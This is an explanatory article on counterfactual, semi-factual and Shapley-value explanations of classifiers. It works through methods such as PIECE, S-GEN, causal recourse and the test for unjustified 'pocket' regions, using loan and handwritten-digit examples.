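People learn little from a change to one pixel, so Kenny and Keane (2020), in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, worked inside the classifier. They used a convolutional neural network, the common type for images, which passes a picture through layers of small computing units. Each unit outputs a number called its activation. PIECE (PlausIble Exceptionality-based Contrastive Explanations) changes activations in the last layer before the decision, where they are zero or positive and units tend to respond to large properties of the picture, such as a closed loop. It then searches for a picture that would produce the changed activations.

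Suppose the classifier correctly labels a handwritten digit as a 9. PIECE first needs another class to move towards. It alters the picture until the classifier gives a different answer, and uses the first one that comes up, say 4. (If the classifier had got the digit wrong, PIECE would use the right class.) It then collects the activations for every training image that the classifier labels as a 4, rightly or wrongly, because the aim is to describe what the classifier has learned. For each unit $i$ it fits a two-part distribution, or hurdle model:

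$$p(x_i) = \begin{cases} 1-\theta_i & \text{if } x_i = 0,\\ \theta_i\, f_i(x_i) & \text{if } x_i > 0. \end{cases}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the share of 4s that activate the unit, and $f_i$ describes how strong the activation is when it occurs.

An activation counts as exceptional if its probability among the 4s is below 5 per cent. The unit may be inactive when it is nearly always active for a 4, active when it is nearly always inactive, or active at an unusually weak or strong level. PIECE skips exceptional activations that already favour the 4. It replaces each of the others with its expected value for a 4, starting with the least probable. Replacing all of them gives a counterfactual, while stopping just before the replacement that would change the class gives a semi-factual.

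The edited activations, $x'$, still have to become a picture. A generative network $G$, which someone has trained on the same images, turns a list of numbers $z$ into a picture, and PIECE searches for the list whose picture comes closest to $x'$:

$$z' = \arg\min_z \|C(G(z)) - x'\|^2 ,$$

where $C$ is the classifier up to the edited layer. In one of Kenny and Keane's examples the result is a 9 with its loop so far open that it resembles a 4, though the classifier still labels it a 9.

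The stopping rule checks the class of the edited activations, but the picture only approximates them, so its class should be checked separately. The published rule also gives some units an odd expected value, because it takes the value from $f_i$, which covers only the images for which the unit is active. If a unit is active for 3 per cent of 4s, PIECE resets it to its average over those images, not to zero, and the unit remains exceptional by the method's own test.

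### How realistic the pictures were

Kenny and Keane first tested counterfactuals, comparing PIECE with four other methods on 163 handwritten digits and with two on 60 small colour photographs. For one measure, they ran each generated image through the classifier 1,000 times with random units switched off and averaged the results. PIECE's digits scored 0.99, against 0.50 to 0.62 for the others. The gap is partly due to the two simplest of the other methods stopping as soon as the class changes, near the classifier's decision boundary, while PIECE replaces every exceptional activation and ends up well inside the new class.

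PIECE's digits were also closer to the nearest training image than the other methods' digits, at a distance of 0.41 against about 1. But Kenny and Keane measured that distance in the layer where PIECE sets activations to typical values, so a good score was likely. A third test gives stronger evidence. For each method, they trained a simple classifier only on the generated digits and tested it on real ones. PIECE's digits gave 69 per cent of the accuracy that the full training set gives, compared with 35 to 44 per cent for the other methods' digits.

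The semi-factual test compared PIECE with the two simplest rival methods on 60 correctly classified digits. A semi-factual scored higher the more its pixels differed from the original. PIECE's semi-factuals differed significantly more than the rivals' did, both at the last step before the class changed and at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way there. On some measures, the semi-factuals became less plausible as they moved further from the original. This is expected, since an image that is still a 9 but almost a 4 is not a typical example of either digit. A large pixel difference doesn't show that people would see a meaningful change.

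*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) later compared machine-made counterfactuals with ones that people produced for handwritten digits and simple drawings. People changed meaningful parts of the image, and their versions were closer to typical members of the new class than to those of the old one. This supports PIECE's choice of target, though the paper tested counterfactuals, not semi-factuals.

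### One activation at a time

PIECE fits a separate distribution to each unit, so it doesn't capture which activations occur together. Suppose half of all 4s have an open top, which activates one unit, and half have a closed top, which activates another. If an image activates both units, PIECE flags neither, because each activation is ordinary for a 4, even though no 4 has both. PIECE can also separate two units that normally rise and fall together. If one has a probability of 4 per cent and the other 6, PIECE changes the first and leaves the second unchanged.

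The generative network repairs some of this damage, because it has learned to draw whole digits and cannot easily draw one of two correlated features without the other. So in PIECE, correlated features move together mostly because of the drawing step, not the statistical model. The repair can change features that the earlier steps never selected, and PIECE does not record which ones.

Kenny and Huang (2023), in *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes*, adapted PIECE to tabular data for a comparison. They fitted one distribution to each column and replaced the values one by one. Their version has no drawing step, so if it lowers a customer's income but the savings were not unusual enough to change, nothing makes the two consistent again.

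### Likely changes and possible ones

Even a perfect model of which features occur together can't establish whether a person could make a recommended change, because that depends on what causes what. Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, consider a counterfactual that recommends a Master's degree and leaves the person's age unchanged. If the person is 28, the generated record is quite likely, because plenty of people aged 28 have a Master's degree. A statistical check covers only this final record, but the person can't get the degree without getting older, since it takes time.

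They call a counterfactual globally feasible if it reaches the desired class, stays within the possible range of each feature and respects the causal relations among them. It is locally feasible if it also suits the particular person, who may be unable to move to another city for family reasons. To find such examples they changed the distance in the usual search. For a feature $v$ with known causes, the search no longer penalises a departure from the original value $x_v$. It penalises a departure from the value that the changed causes predict:

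$$\text{Dist}\bigl(x_v^{\text{cf}},\; f(\text{causes of } v \text{ in } x^{\text{cf}})\bigr).$$

A search with this penalty has a reason to raise the age when it raises the level of education.

Mahajan and colleagues tested their methods against an earlier one that steers its examples towards likely records. For one test they deliberately selected census records in which older people tended to have low incomes, so that lowering age would misleadingly appear to raise income. The earlier method always reached the target class, but only about 40 per cent of its examples respected the constraints on age and education. On a small artificial dataset, none of its examples respected the constraints. Because the census sample was chosen to mislead, the 40 per cent figure is no guide to ordinary data, but the test does show that a search that follows the data can suggest lowering a person's age.

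### When income rises and savings follow

Computer scientists call the actions that would reverse an unfavourable automated decision algorithmic recourse. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that a counterfactual tells people where they need to get to but not how to get there. In their example, a bank lends if

$$\text{salary} + 5 \times \text{savings} \ge \$225{,}000 .$$

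An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, which gives $200,000, so the bank refuses. If savings stay at $25,000, the salary has to reach $100,000. But suppose people in this world save 30 per cent of their salary:

$$\text{savings} = 0.3 \times \text{salary} + U .$$

This equation is a small structural causal model, which is a set of equations that compute each feature from its direct causes and a leftover term, $U$, for everything else about the person. The applicant's own figures give $U = 25{,}000 - 22{,}500 = \$2{,}500$. Putting the new salary and this $U$ into the equation gives the new savings. At a salary of $90,000, the savings become $29,500 and the total is $237,500, so the bank lends. If savings stayed at $25,000, the total would be only $215,000 and the bank would refuse. When savings rise with salary, a salary of $85,000 is just enough to get the loan.

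The same bank example shows how this affects an "even if" explanation. A second customer with the same $U$ earns $100,000, has $32,500 in savings and gets the loan. She is thinking of working fewer hours, which would reduce her income to $75,000.

| Change | Savings held fixed | Savings follow |
|---|---|---|
| First applicant's salary rises to $90,000 | $215,000, refuse | $237,500, accept |
| Second customer's salary falls to $75,000 | $237,500, accept | $200,000, refuse |

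"Even if you earned $75,000, you would still get the loan" is true if only the applicant's salary changes. Her savings are the supporting feature, but they would also fall if she took the pay cut. The sentence is right if she reapplies the next day, before her balance has changed, but wrong once her savings have fallen to the level that goes with her new salary. The equation contains no dates, so whoever gives the explanation has to say which moment it is about.

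Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing exactly the features that differ in a counterfactual guarantees the promised result only if those features do not affect the others. Search methods that ignore such effects are still used. For example, *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (November 2026) uses the usual counterfactual search, with protected traits such as sex held fixed and no term for the effect of one feature on another.

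A causal model can also be wrong. If the first applicant actually saved only 10 per cent of any extra salary, a raise to $85,000 would bring his savings to $26,000 and the total to $215,000, and the bank would refuse him again.

### S-GEN and the customer who already has the loan

Kenny and Huang focus on people who have received a favourable decision. They argue that telling a rejected applicant "even if you doubled your savings, we would still refuse" is of doubtful use and makes the situation seem hopeless. But a successful applicant may want to make a smaller down payment or work fewer hours, and a bank has little reason to tell them that this would be acceptable. S-GEN (Semifactual-recourse GENeration) looks for such options.

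It replaces the usual aim of a large distance with gain, meaning how much the person benefits. S-GEN measures gain after the causal model has passed each change on to its effects. For $m$ suggested actions $a_1, \dots, a_m$, it solves

$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_m} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} P(x,a_i)\,G(x,a_i) + \gamma R \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{x' \text{ near } x_i} h(x') > \tfrac{1}{2} .$$

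$G$ is the gain, $P$ is the plausibility, and $R$ rewards suggestions that differ from each other, with weight $\gamma$. The record $x_i$ is the result of action $a_i$ and its effects, and $h$ is the classifier's score for a good outcome. The condition requires every record within a small distance of the semi-factual to get the good outcome too. Kenny and Huang include it because a person who uses the explanation to borrow more may need six months to find a house, and may get another credit card in the meantime.

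The causal version increases the gain in small steps, and stops before the semi-factual or any sampled neighbour would lose the good outcome. It needs both a causal model and a classifier whose output changes smoothly with its inputs. Kenny and Huang leave plausibility out of the causal tests because they assume the causal model guarantees it. This assumption seems too strong, because their model sets the chosen feature to its new value regardless of that feature's own causes, so the new value can be inconsistent with those causes. Mahajan and colleagues avoid this by letting the causes continue to act, because a person's rent, for example, cannot rise above their income.

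Causal models are often unavailable, so there is also a version without one. It uses a genetic algorithm and measures plausibility by the distance to the nearest training record. This version doesn't automatically adjust savings when income changes, so the two change together only if the search happens to find a record in which both change and that record scores well.

### What S-GEN achieved

The causal tests used census records and criminal records from COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. On the census data, the average gain was 0.055 when Kenny and Huang counted only the person's own actions and 0.063 when they also counted the effects of those actions. They also searched for the smallest change that would make the person lose the good outcome. That change lay beyond the required distance for 87 per cent of S-GEN's suggestions, compared with 54 per cent for an adapted recourse method that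 aims at such robustness and 7 per cent for one that does not.

These gains depend on which changes Kenny and Huang counted as benefits. On the census data, they counted growing older, getting more education and marrying, so effects in those directions added to the total. On COMPAS, they counted having more prior offences as a benefit, though few defendants would agree. They say a real user would have to define what counts as a gain. Until one does, the higher figure shows that effects change the total, but not that people end up better off.

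In Kenny and Huang's tests without a causal model, S-GEN had the best average on gain, plausibility, robustness and diversity over three datasets, ahead of adapted versions of PIECE and two other methods. In their 2024 comparison, however, Aryal and Keane found that PIECE's examples lay closer to the training data than S-GEN's on six of seven datasets, while S-GEN's lay further from the customer's original record on all seven. The choice of data may explain part of the disagreement, since the one dataset where S-GEN's examples lay closer to the training data was Lending Club, which Kenny and Huang also used. On German Credit, the other loan dataset the two studies share, Kenny and Huang found S-GEN significantly worse than a rival on plausibility. In Aryal and Keane's comparison, KLEOR, which retrieves real cases, beat both generators on plausibility on all seven datasets.

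Kenny and Huang also asked 15 people to rate the usefulness of explanations from 1 to 5, in three scenarios where a bank accepted a loan and three where it refused. The semi-factuals came from S-GEN and the counterfactuals from DiCE, a popular generator. For accepted loans, the semi-factuals averaged 3.60 and the counterfactuals 2.33. For refused loans the order reversed, with 2.60 for semi-factuals and 4.53 for counterfactuals. Kenny and Huang averaged each person's ratings before comparing them, which is the right way to treat repeated answers from a small group.

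The result is believable but narrow. A counterfactual shows an accepted customer how she could have lost the loan, so it isn't surprising that people would rather hear about a better deal. The study also used German Credit, which S-GEN handled without a causal model, so it didn't test whether explanations serve people better when changing a feature also changes the features it affects. Aryal and Keane list this study among the user studies they think have design flaws.

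One of its scenarios shows a difficulty with changing several features at once. Kate borrows $932 and has two or three credit cards. According to the explanation, the bank would still accept her application if she borrowed $2,841 and had four or five cards. She may want the extra money but not the extra cards. She can guess that the bank would accept the larger loan with the cards she has, but the explanation doesn't cover that case.

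### What a bundle of changes hides

As with the toy data, moving several features at once hides which of them the classifier used. For example, the first applicant from Karimi and colleagues' example could apply to three banks. The first adds salary to five times savings, as before. The second requires only a salary of $85,000, and the third requires only savings of $28,000. When his savings rise with his salary, all three banks start to accept him at a salary of exactly $85,000, so all three would give him the same explanation. But if he instead inherits $6,000 and his salary stays the same, the first and third banks lend to him and the second still refuses.

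The reply is that people can act only in the world where features move together. Someone who gets a pay rise will have higher savings whether or not the bank looks at savings, and wants to know what the bank will then decide. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) treats "why was I rejected?" and how to change the outcome as separate questions that need different technical treatment. The bundle answers the second question better but the first one poorly. Even someone who only wants to act sometimes needs an answer to the first, because features sometimes change separately, as the inheritance example shows.

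A bank can report both the salary that would suffice with savings held fixed and the salary that would suffice with savings changing along with salary. The first bank's answers are $100,000 and $85,000. The second bank's answers are both $85,000, because it ignores savings. At the third bank, no salary is enough while savings stay fixed. Reporting both answers distinguishes all three banks but requires one more search. The answer with savings fixed may still rely on an untested kind of record.

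### Putting the dependencies into the classifier

PIECE and S-GEN explain a classifier that somebody else has built, and have to bring their own model of how features go together. Liao, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers*, build that model into the classifier. For each class $c$, it describes every feature as a weighted sum of certain other features, its parents in a diagram of arrows, plus normally distributed noise:

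$$X_i \mid \text{parents},\, c \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\Bigl(\sum_{j} w_{ij}^c X_j + b_i^c,\; \sigma_{i|c}^2\Bigr).$$

It classifies a record by calculating how probable the record would be in each class, weighting each probability by how common the class is, and picking the class with the larger result. If savings in an "approve" class are about 30 per cent of salary, for example, a record that breaks this pattern is less probable in that class.

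The search for a counterfactual uses the same information. Its distance measure accounts for correlations, so moving two correlated features together counts as a smaller change than moving one alone. If two features have equal spread and a correlation of 0.9, the standard form of this measure, the Mahalanobis distance, is 1.03 for moving both up by one unit and 2.29 for moving only one. The search also requires the new decision to hold under every small deviation from the recommended change.

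Liao and colleagues ran the search 25 times in each setting on data about banknotes, diabetes and radar signals. Solving the problem directly took well under a second on the banknote and diabetes data. On the radar data, which has 32 features, one or two runs in each setting with dependencies exceeded the one-hour limit. The tests measured speed and robustness, but not whether a person could carry out the recommended changes.

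Liao and colleagues say that their arrows describe dependencies, not the results of interventions. This matters because their distance treats raising salary along with savings the same as raising savings along with salary, even though saving more does not increase a person's salary. The approach also requires the bank to adopt this classifier, so it cannot help explain a random forest already in use.

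It also does not guarantee realistic examples. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that when the classes are far apart, a counterfactual can fall in a region where data are scarce. The classifier compares two probabilities, and both can be tiny. If the classes are equally common and a record has a density of $10^{-9}$ under "approve" and $10^{-10}$ under "refuse", the classifier approves it with 91 per cent confidence, although such a record would almost never occur in either class.

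## Counterfactuals that no training data supports

A classifier's confident answer about an input unlike its training data may be a sensible extension of what it learned from real cases. It may instead come from a pocket, an isolated patch of the target class that contains no real case. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, developed a test for pockets and used it to measure how often counterfactuals land in them.

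### How a pocket forms

Suppose a bank lends to poorer customers, because a state scheme guarantees their loans, and to rich ones, who can repay without help, but refuses people in between. Savings are usually about 30 per cent of salary. Its past customers form three groups, with salaries around $25,000, $60,000 and $100,000 and savings around $7,500, $18,000 and $30,000. The bank trains a tiny random forest, in which three trees decide by majority vote:

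- The salary tree refuses salaries between $40,000 and $80,000 and accepts all others.
- The savings tree refuses savings between $12,000 and $24,000 and accepts all others.
- The mixed tree accepts anyone with savings below $12,000 or a salary above $80,000 and refuses everyone else.

Each tree is right about every past customer. Together they give these decisions:

| | Salary below $40,000 | $40,000 to $80,000 | Above $80,000 |
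|---|---|---|---|
| Savings above $24,000 | accept | refuse | accept (past customers) |
| $12,000 to $24,000 | refuse | refuse (past customers) | accept |
| Below $12,000 | accept (past customers) | accept | accept |

The top left cell is a pocket. Two of the three trees accept there, but refusals separate it from every customer the bank has accepted. No single tree has this pocket.

The bank refuses a woman who earns $38,000 and has $14,000 saved. A counterfactual search finds that she would get the loan if she had just over $24,000 saved. In that record her savings have risen but her salary has not, although the two normally rise together. Her salary is now a supporting feature, and a strange one, because a pay rise to $45,000 would lose her the loan. The pocket is also fragile. If the bank retrains the forest and the savings tree comes out like the mixed tree, the forest still classifies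 every past customer correctly, but the pocket disappears and the bank refuses her even after she has saved the extra $10,000.

Separating a feature from the features it usually occurs with doesn't always lead to a pocket. No past customer had a salary above $80,000 and savings below $12,000 either, but that cell connects to accepted customers on both sides.

### The connectedness test

Under Laugel and colleagues' definition, a training example $a$ justifies a counterfactual $e$ if the model $f$ classifies $a$ correctly, puts $e$ in the same class, and allows a continuous path between them that never leaves the class. Formally, there must be a continuous function $h$ from $[0,1]$ to the input space with

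$$h(0) = a, \qquad h(1) = e, \qquad f(h(t)) = f(e) \ \text{ for all } t .$$

A counterfactual is unjustified if no training example justifies it. In the bank's table, the test is whether the woman's salary could rise to match her new savings, or her savings could fall back, without a refusal at any point along the way.

Nobody can check every point on every path, so Laugel and colleagues replace the path with a chain of points in the same class, each less than a small distance $\varepsilon$ from the next. To examine the area around an input $x$, their procedure first finds $a_0$, the nearest correctly classified training example from another class. Since $a_0$ is itself a justified counterfactual, there is little reason to search farther away for a close one. The procedure then draws random points from the ball around $x$ that just reaches $a_0$ and keeps those the classifier assigns to $a_0$'s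 class.

The clustering algorithm DBSCAN links any two of these points closer than $\varepsilon$. Points in the same cluster as $a_0$ are justified. The other clusters may still connect to real data outside the ball, so the procedure extends the sampling outwards in shells, each reaching the next training example of that class. It stops when every cluster has either joined a real example or stopped growing, and the clusters that never join one are pockets.

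The result depends on how densely the points cover the space. With too few points, the procedure can miss a small pocket, and with too large an $\varepsilon$, a chain can jump across a thin strip of the other class. Keeping the gaps to a tenth of the ball's radius takes roughly a hundred points with two features and ten billion with ten, so the procedure suits only data with few features.

### How often counterfactuals are unjustified

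Laugel and colleagues tested random forests of 200 trees on four datasets: measurements of iris flowers, an artificial set of two interlocking crescents, Boston house prices, and criminal records used to predict reoffending. On the Boston data they also trained a support vector machine, which draws a smoother boundary. They ran three counterfactual methods on the inputs most at risk, where pockets made up at least a quarter of the target class nearby. HCLS searches for the most confident answer within a set distance, Growing Spheres for the closest input in another class, and LORE for an input that changes the fewest features.

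| Data and classifier | Test inputs with a pocket nearby | Justified: HCLS | Justified: Growing Spheres | Justified: LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, forest | 41% | 63% | 63% | 70% |
| Crescents, forest | 37% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Boston, forest | 63% | 86% | 84% | 100% |
| Boston, support vector machine | 29% | 95% | 93% | 100% |
| Reoffending, forest | 81% | 94% | 94% | 98% |

The 81 per cent for reoffending counts every input with any pocket within reach. Even among the inputs most at risk, only 2 to 6 per cent of counterfactuals landed in one, so the figure is less alarming than it looks. The iris flowers gave the worst results, but few of them can have met the threshold for this test, because pockets took up a very small share of their surroundings on average.

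Some classifiers have no pockets. Logistic regression divides the input space with a flat boundary, so each class occupies one connected region. A classifier that copies the class of the nearest training example also has none, because moving a point straight towards that example never makes a different example the nearest. This classifier memorises its data, so pockets are not simply a symptom of overfitting. A follow-up by the same group, *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning*, confirmed that the choice of learning algorithm matters a great deal, and found that counterfactual methods can reduce the risk of landing in a pocket by searching farther from the original input.

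A justified counterfactual can still be unrealistic, because the path connecting it to real data may pass through regions that contain no data. A linear model has no pockets, but it can still have the kind of unrealistic counterfactuals that Williams and colleagues found. In the toy data, if A and B can take any value from 0 to 1 and each rule switches at ½, the impossible record (0, 1) passes the connectedness test under all four rules.

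Distance from real data therefore needs its own measure. In *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019), it is the distance from the counterfactual $e$ to the nearest correctly classified example of its class, $a_0$, divided by the distance from $a_0$ to its own nearest neighbour in that class:

$$P(e) = \frac{d(e, a_0)}{\min_{x_i} d(a_0, x_i)} .$$

For one iris flower, Growing Spheres returned a counterfactual with a score of 0.82, about as close to the data as real flowers are to each other. HCLS returned one with a score of 12.98.

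### Keeping the search near real data

The most direct remedy is to require a minimum density. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, look for the closest input $\tilde{x}$ that gets the desired answer $y'$ and is common enough among real members of that class:

$$\min_{\tilde{x}} \, d(x, \tilde{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\tilde{x}) = y', \quad \hat{p}_{y'}(\tilde{x}) \ge \delta .$$

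They estimate the density $\hat{p}_{y'}$ with a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped distributions fitted to the data. To speed up the search, they replace the sum with its largest term. That term is never greater than the sum, so any input that passes the simpler test also has a density of at least $\delta$ under the full mixture. This guarantee applies to the fitted mixture, not necessarily to the true density. For example, a single Gaussian fitted to the bank's accepted customers would peak at a salary of around $62,500, among people the bank refuses.

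*FACE* (2019) picks a real record from the training data as the counterfactual and connects it to the original through a chain of other training records, preferring dense regions. Artelt and Hammer point out that choosing only from the training data is a serious restriction when data are sparse. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) builds on *FACE* by using a statistical model of the features to score how likely each stretch of the path is.

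Reconstruction error gives a softer constraint. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. When trained on real data, it tends to reconstruct inputs similar to that data more accurately than others, so a search can penalize the difference between a candidate and its reconstruction. Artelt and Hammer consider this promising but note that it guarantees nothing, since a large enough gain elsewhere in the objective can outweigh the penalty.

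A generative model can also be used to search for counterfactuals. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, compress a customer's record with a variational autoencoder, then make small changes to the compressed version and expand it again until the classifier's answer flips. In their invented example, a poor method's advice to a 22-year-old without a degree is to raise her monthly income from $2,500 to $10,000, although hardly anyone of her age and education earns that much. Their own method takes such fixed features as given and looks for changes typical of similar people. It has no formal guarantee of realistic results, because they depend on the quality of the autoencoder. In their experiments, the more realistic suggestions were also harder to carry out, as measured by how many percentiles a person would have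 to move.

### A plausible explanation of a bad model

The bank's model really does contain this pocket. If a clerk enters a salary of $38,000 and savings of $25,000, the model approves the loan, but if the clerk raises the salary to $45,000, the model refuses it. A search that accepts only plausible records will never reveal this, so the bank may never learn about the fault.

Artelt and Hammer prove that if a classifier makes no errors on the real distribution, its plausible counterfactuals do not depend on the classifier. Any input dense enough to count as plausible already gets the right answer, so the search could use the data alone. Artelt and Hammer present this as a way to simplify the computation, but it also means that such an explanation gives no information specific to the model, as with the four rules in the toy data.

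Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, argue that an explanation should be faithful first and plausible second. They call a counterfactual faithful if it is consistent with what the model has learned about a class, whereas Pawelczyk and colleagues use the word for counterfactuals close to the real data. Their method, ECCCo, guides the search with the classifier's energy (minus its raw score for the target class) and a penalty for uncertain predictions, without using an outside model of the data.

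They compared it with REVISE, which searches inside an autoencoder much as Pawelczyk and colleagues' method does. They used data on California house prices to explain two groups of neural networks. One group was trained in the ordinary way, and the other was also trained to generate realistic examples. Implausibility is a counterfactual's average distance from real members of the target class, so lower is better.

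| Method | Ordinary networks | Networks also trained to generate |
|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 1.94 | 0.69 |

Someone who saw only REVISE's counterfactuals would think the two equally sound. ECCCo's counterfactuals show that the ordinary networks have learned a much less realistic version of the target class. On those networks, though, ECCCo's lead on faithfulness itself was small, at 3.69 against 3.96 (again, lower is better), and the measure relies on the same energy that ECCCo uses in its search. ECCCo also needs a model whose output changes smoothly, which rules out the random forests where Laugel and colleagues found most of their pockets.

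### Counterfactual Training

If the trouble lies in the model, engineers can try to fix it there. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, generate counterfactuals while the model is still learning and use them to correct it. Each round takes a training example, searches for a counterfactual $x'$ in a randomly chosen target class $y^+$, and pairs it with a real member of that class, $x^+$. With $\mathcal{E}$ for the energy, training minimises

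$$\text{classification error} + \lambda_1\bigl[\mathcal{E}(x^+, y^+) - \mathcal{E}(x', y^+)\bigr] + \lambda_2\,(\text{adversarial error}) + \lambda_3\,(\text{size of the energies}) .$$

The bracketed term raises the model's score for the target class at the real example and lowers it at the counterfactual. If the search has found a pocket of the class that no training data supports, lowering the score there removes the pocket from the class. As counterfactuals come to resemble real examples, the two effects cancel. For the adversarial error, the method reuses half-finished counterfactuals, in which no feature has changed much, and trains the model to keep them in their original class.

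They compared the result with ordinary training on nine datasets, using ECCCo to generate the counterfactuals. The table gives the percentage reduction in average distance to the target class, the reduction in mismatch between the whole set of counterfactuals and the real class, and the share of searches that reached the target class. An asterisk marks changes that were not significant at the 1 per cent level.

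| Dataset | Distance | Mismatch | Successful searches, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters | 26 | 51 | 100% → 100% |
| Concentric circles | 59 | 94 | 51% → 100% |
| Interlocking moons | 20 | 8* | 100% → 100% |
| Overlapping clusters | −2* | −28* | 98% → 86% |
| Census income | 0* | 34 | 99% → 68% |
| California housing | 11 | 63 | 100% → 100% |
| Credit card default | 10 | 50 | 100% → 72% |
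| Give Me Some Credit | 11 | 25 | 100% → 94% |
| Handwritten digits | 6 | −70* | 100% → 100% |

Counterfactual Training did not improve distance or mismatch for overlapping clusters. It also made no difference to distance on the census data, where Altmeyer and colleagues suspect that the many categorical features left too few usable counterfactuals to train on. The distance and mismatch figures cover only successful searches. On the census and credit card data, about three in ten searches failed after Counterfactual Training, compared with almost none before, so some of the gain may come from leaving out hard cases. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that longer searches would find more counterfactuals.

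In a separate test they barred changes to certain features, such as age. The change needed to reach the target class shrank by 66 per cent on Give Me Some Credit, but grew by 18 per cent on credit card default and 35 per cent on the digits. Accuracy on ordinary test data fell substantially on Give Me Some Credit but not on the other datasets.

None of this shows that pockets have gone, because the study did not test for connectedness, and average distance can miss a pocket entirely. The study's distance measure adds the gaps in salary and savings. If the bank's accepted customers are split equally between the low and high earners, a typical low earner and a record in the pocket with a salary of $38,000 and savings of $25,000 are both $48,750 from the accepted customers on average. The mismatch measure would detect the difference because it compares whole distributions, but it was the noisier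 of the two. On the digits, its standard error was about three times the size of the effect.

Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, trained new classifiers entirely on plausible counterfactuals, each labelled with its target class. On bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird, accuracy on the hardest group was 76 per cent, compared with 65 per cent after ordinary training, while overall accuracy fell by about one point. Counterfactuals made without the plausibility term gave only 63 per cent on the hardest group. The advantage of the plausible counterfactuals may have come from the density estimate used to make them plausible, which would fit the objection that such counterfactuals reflect the data as well as the model. But they also changed fewer pixels, and the experiment doesn't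 show which difference raised the accuracy.

### Auditing a model or deciding what to do

The usual reply to the objection is that the right counterfactual depends on who will use it. A plausibility constraint hides the faults an auditor is looking for. An applicant needs advice that will still hold when she reapplies. Saving another $10,000 on a salary of $38,000 could take years, and the bank may well have retrained its model by then.

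This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but timing matters as much as the reader's role. If the woman inherited the $10,000 tomorrow, she would fall in the pocket and get the loan.

A plausibility constraint doesn't guarantee that people can follow the advice, and it can also make explanations harder to learn from. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) had people feed imaginary aliens over twelve rounds and work out which plants made the herd grow. After every second round, half the players saw the closest counterfactual to their last choice and the other half saw one taken from the training data. Among the 74 players who passed the quality checks, those who saw the closest ones had larger herds by the last two rounds, although the two groups found the feedback equally useful. But the game's rule covered every combination of plants, so combinations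 missing from the training data were still possible. The result therefore shows that people learn less from counterfactuals further from their own choice, but not that they can safely learn from ones in regions without training data.

For the woman with $14,000, past cases better support an answer that her question ruled out. With savings below $12,000, she would fall in the same cell as the poorer customers whose loans the state guarantees, though she may not like being told that she has saved too much. The bank's engineers need to know about the other answer, because their model would approve people with low salaries and large savings, and nobody has checked whether the scheme would cover them.

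## An outlier detector explained with Shapley values

When features are correlated, a Shapley value with marginal filling averages the model's output over many records that combine parts of unrelated cases. Frye and colleagues built an experiment with a known correct explanation to see how often this makes the Shapley explanation wrong.

The synthetic dataset has 10,000 points with 20 numerical features each. Every point has a hidden value of either 0 or 1. In 99 per cent of the points, all 20 features are noisy copies of the hidden value, so they are all close to 0 or all close to 1. The other 1 per cent are outliers, in which the first five features are close to the opposite value. An outlier might have five features near 0 and fifteen near 1. For any feature, values near 0 and values near 1 each occur in about half of the data, so only the combination is unusual.

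Frye and colleagues then trained an isolation forest, which cuts the data at random places and scores a point as an outlier if a few cuts separate it from the rest. It classified every point correctly at all eight noise levels they tried. The outliers are outliers because their first five features break correlations that hold in 99 per cent of the data, so the researchers counted an explanation as correct only if those five features had the five largest Shapley values.

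With marginal filling, a quarter of the explanations were wrong even at the lowest noise level, and two thirds when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.15. Conditional filling produced far fewer errors across the whole range of noise levels. In one example, marginal filling assigned more credit to feature 7, which agrees with the majority, than to features 2, 4 and 5, which do not.

### Outliers that the filling creates

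A simplified case without noise shows why the credit is misplaced. Suppose the detector outputs 0 when all of a point's features are equal and 1 otherwise. The point to explain has five 0s followed by fifteen 1s. Outliers are rare enough in the data to ignore when filling in values.

Suppose feature 7 is revealed first and its value is 1. Conditional filling sets the other features to 1 as well, and the detector outputs 0. Marginal filling takes the other nineteen values from a random point, and half the time they are all 0. The detector then receives a single 1 among nineteen 0s and outputs 1. The average output under marginal filling therefore rises from 0 to ½, and feature 7 is credited with a disagreement that the filling created. Any other feature revealed first would get the same credit.

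The full Shapley values average each feature's effect on the output over random orders. Under conditional filling, the output jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a 0 and a 1 have both appeared. The order starts with one of the fifteen 1s three quarters of the time, in which case the first 0 causes the jump. The five 0s therefore share ¾ of the credit, and the fifteen 1s share ¼. Under marginal filling, half of the credit goes to whichever feature comes first, and the other half is split as it is under conditional filling.

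| Filling | Each of the five | Each of the fifteen | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.150 | 0.017 | 9 to 1 |
| Marginal | 0.100 | 0.033 | 3 to 1 |

Marginal filling still ranks the features correctly here, but with a smaller gap between their scores. A real isolation forest gives graded scores, and its training data contained no points with a single 1 among nineteen 0s. Its scores for such points can easily be uneven enough to reverse the ranking, which probably explains many of the errors.

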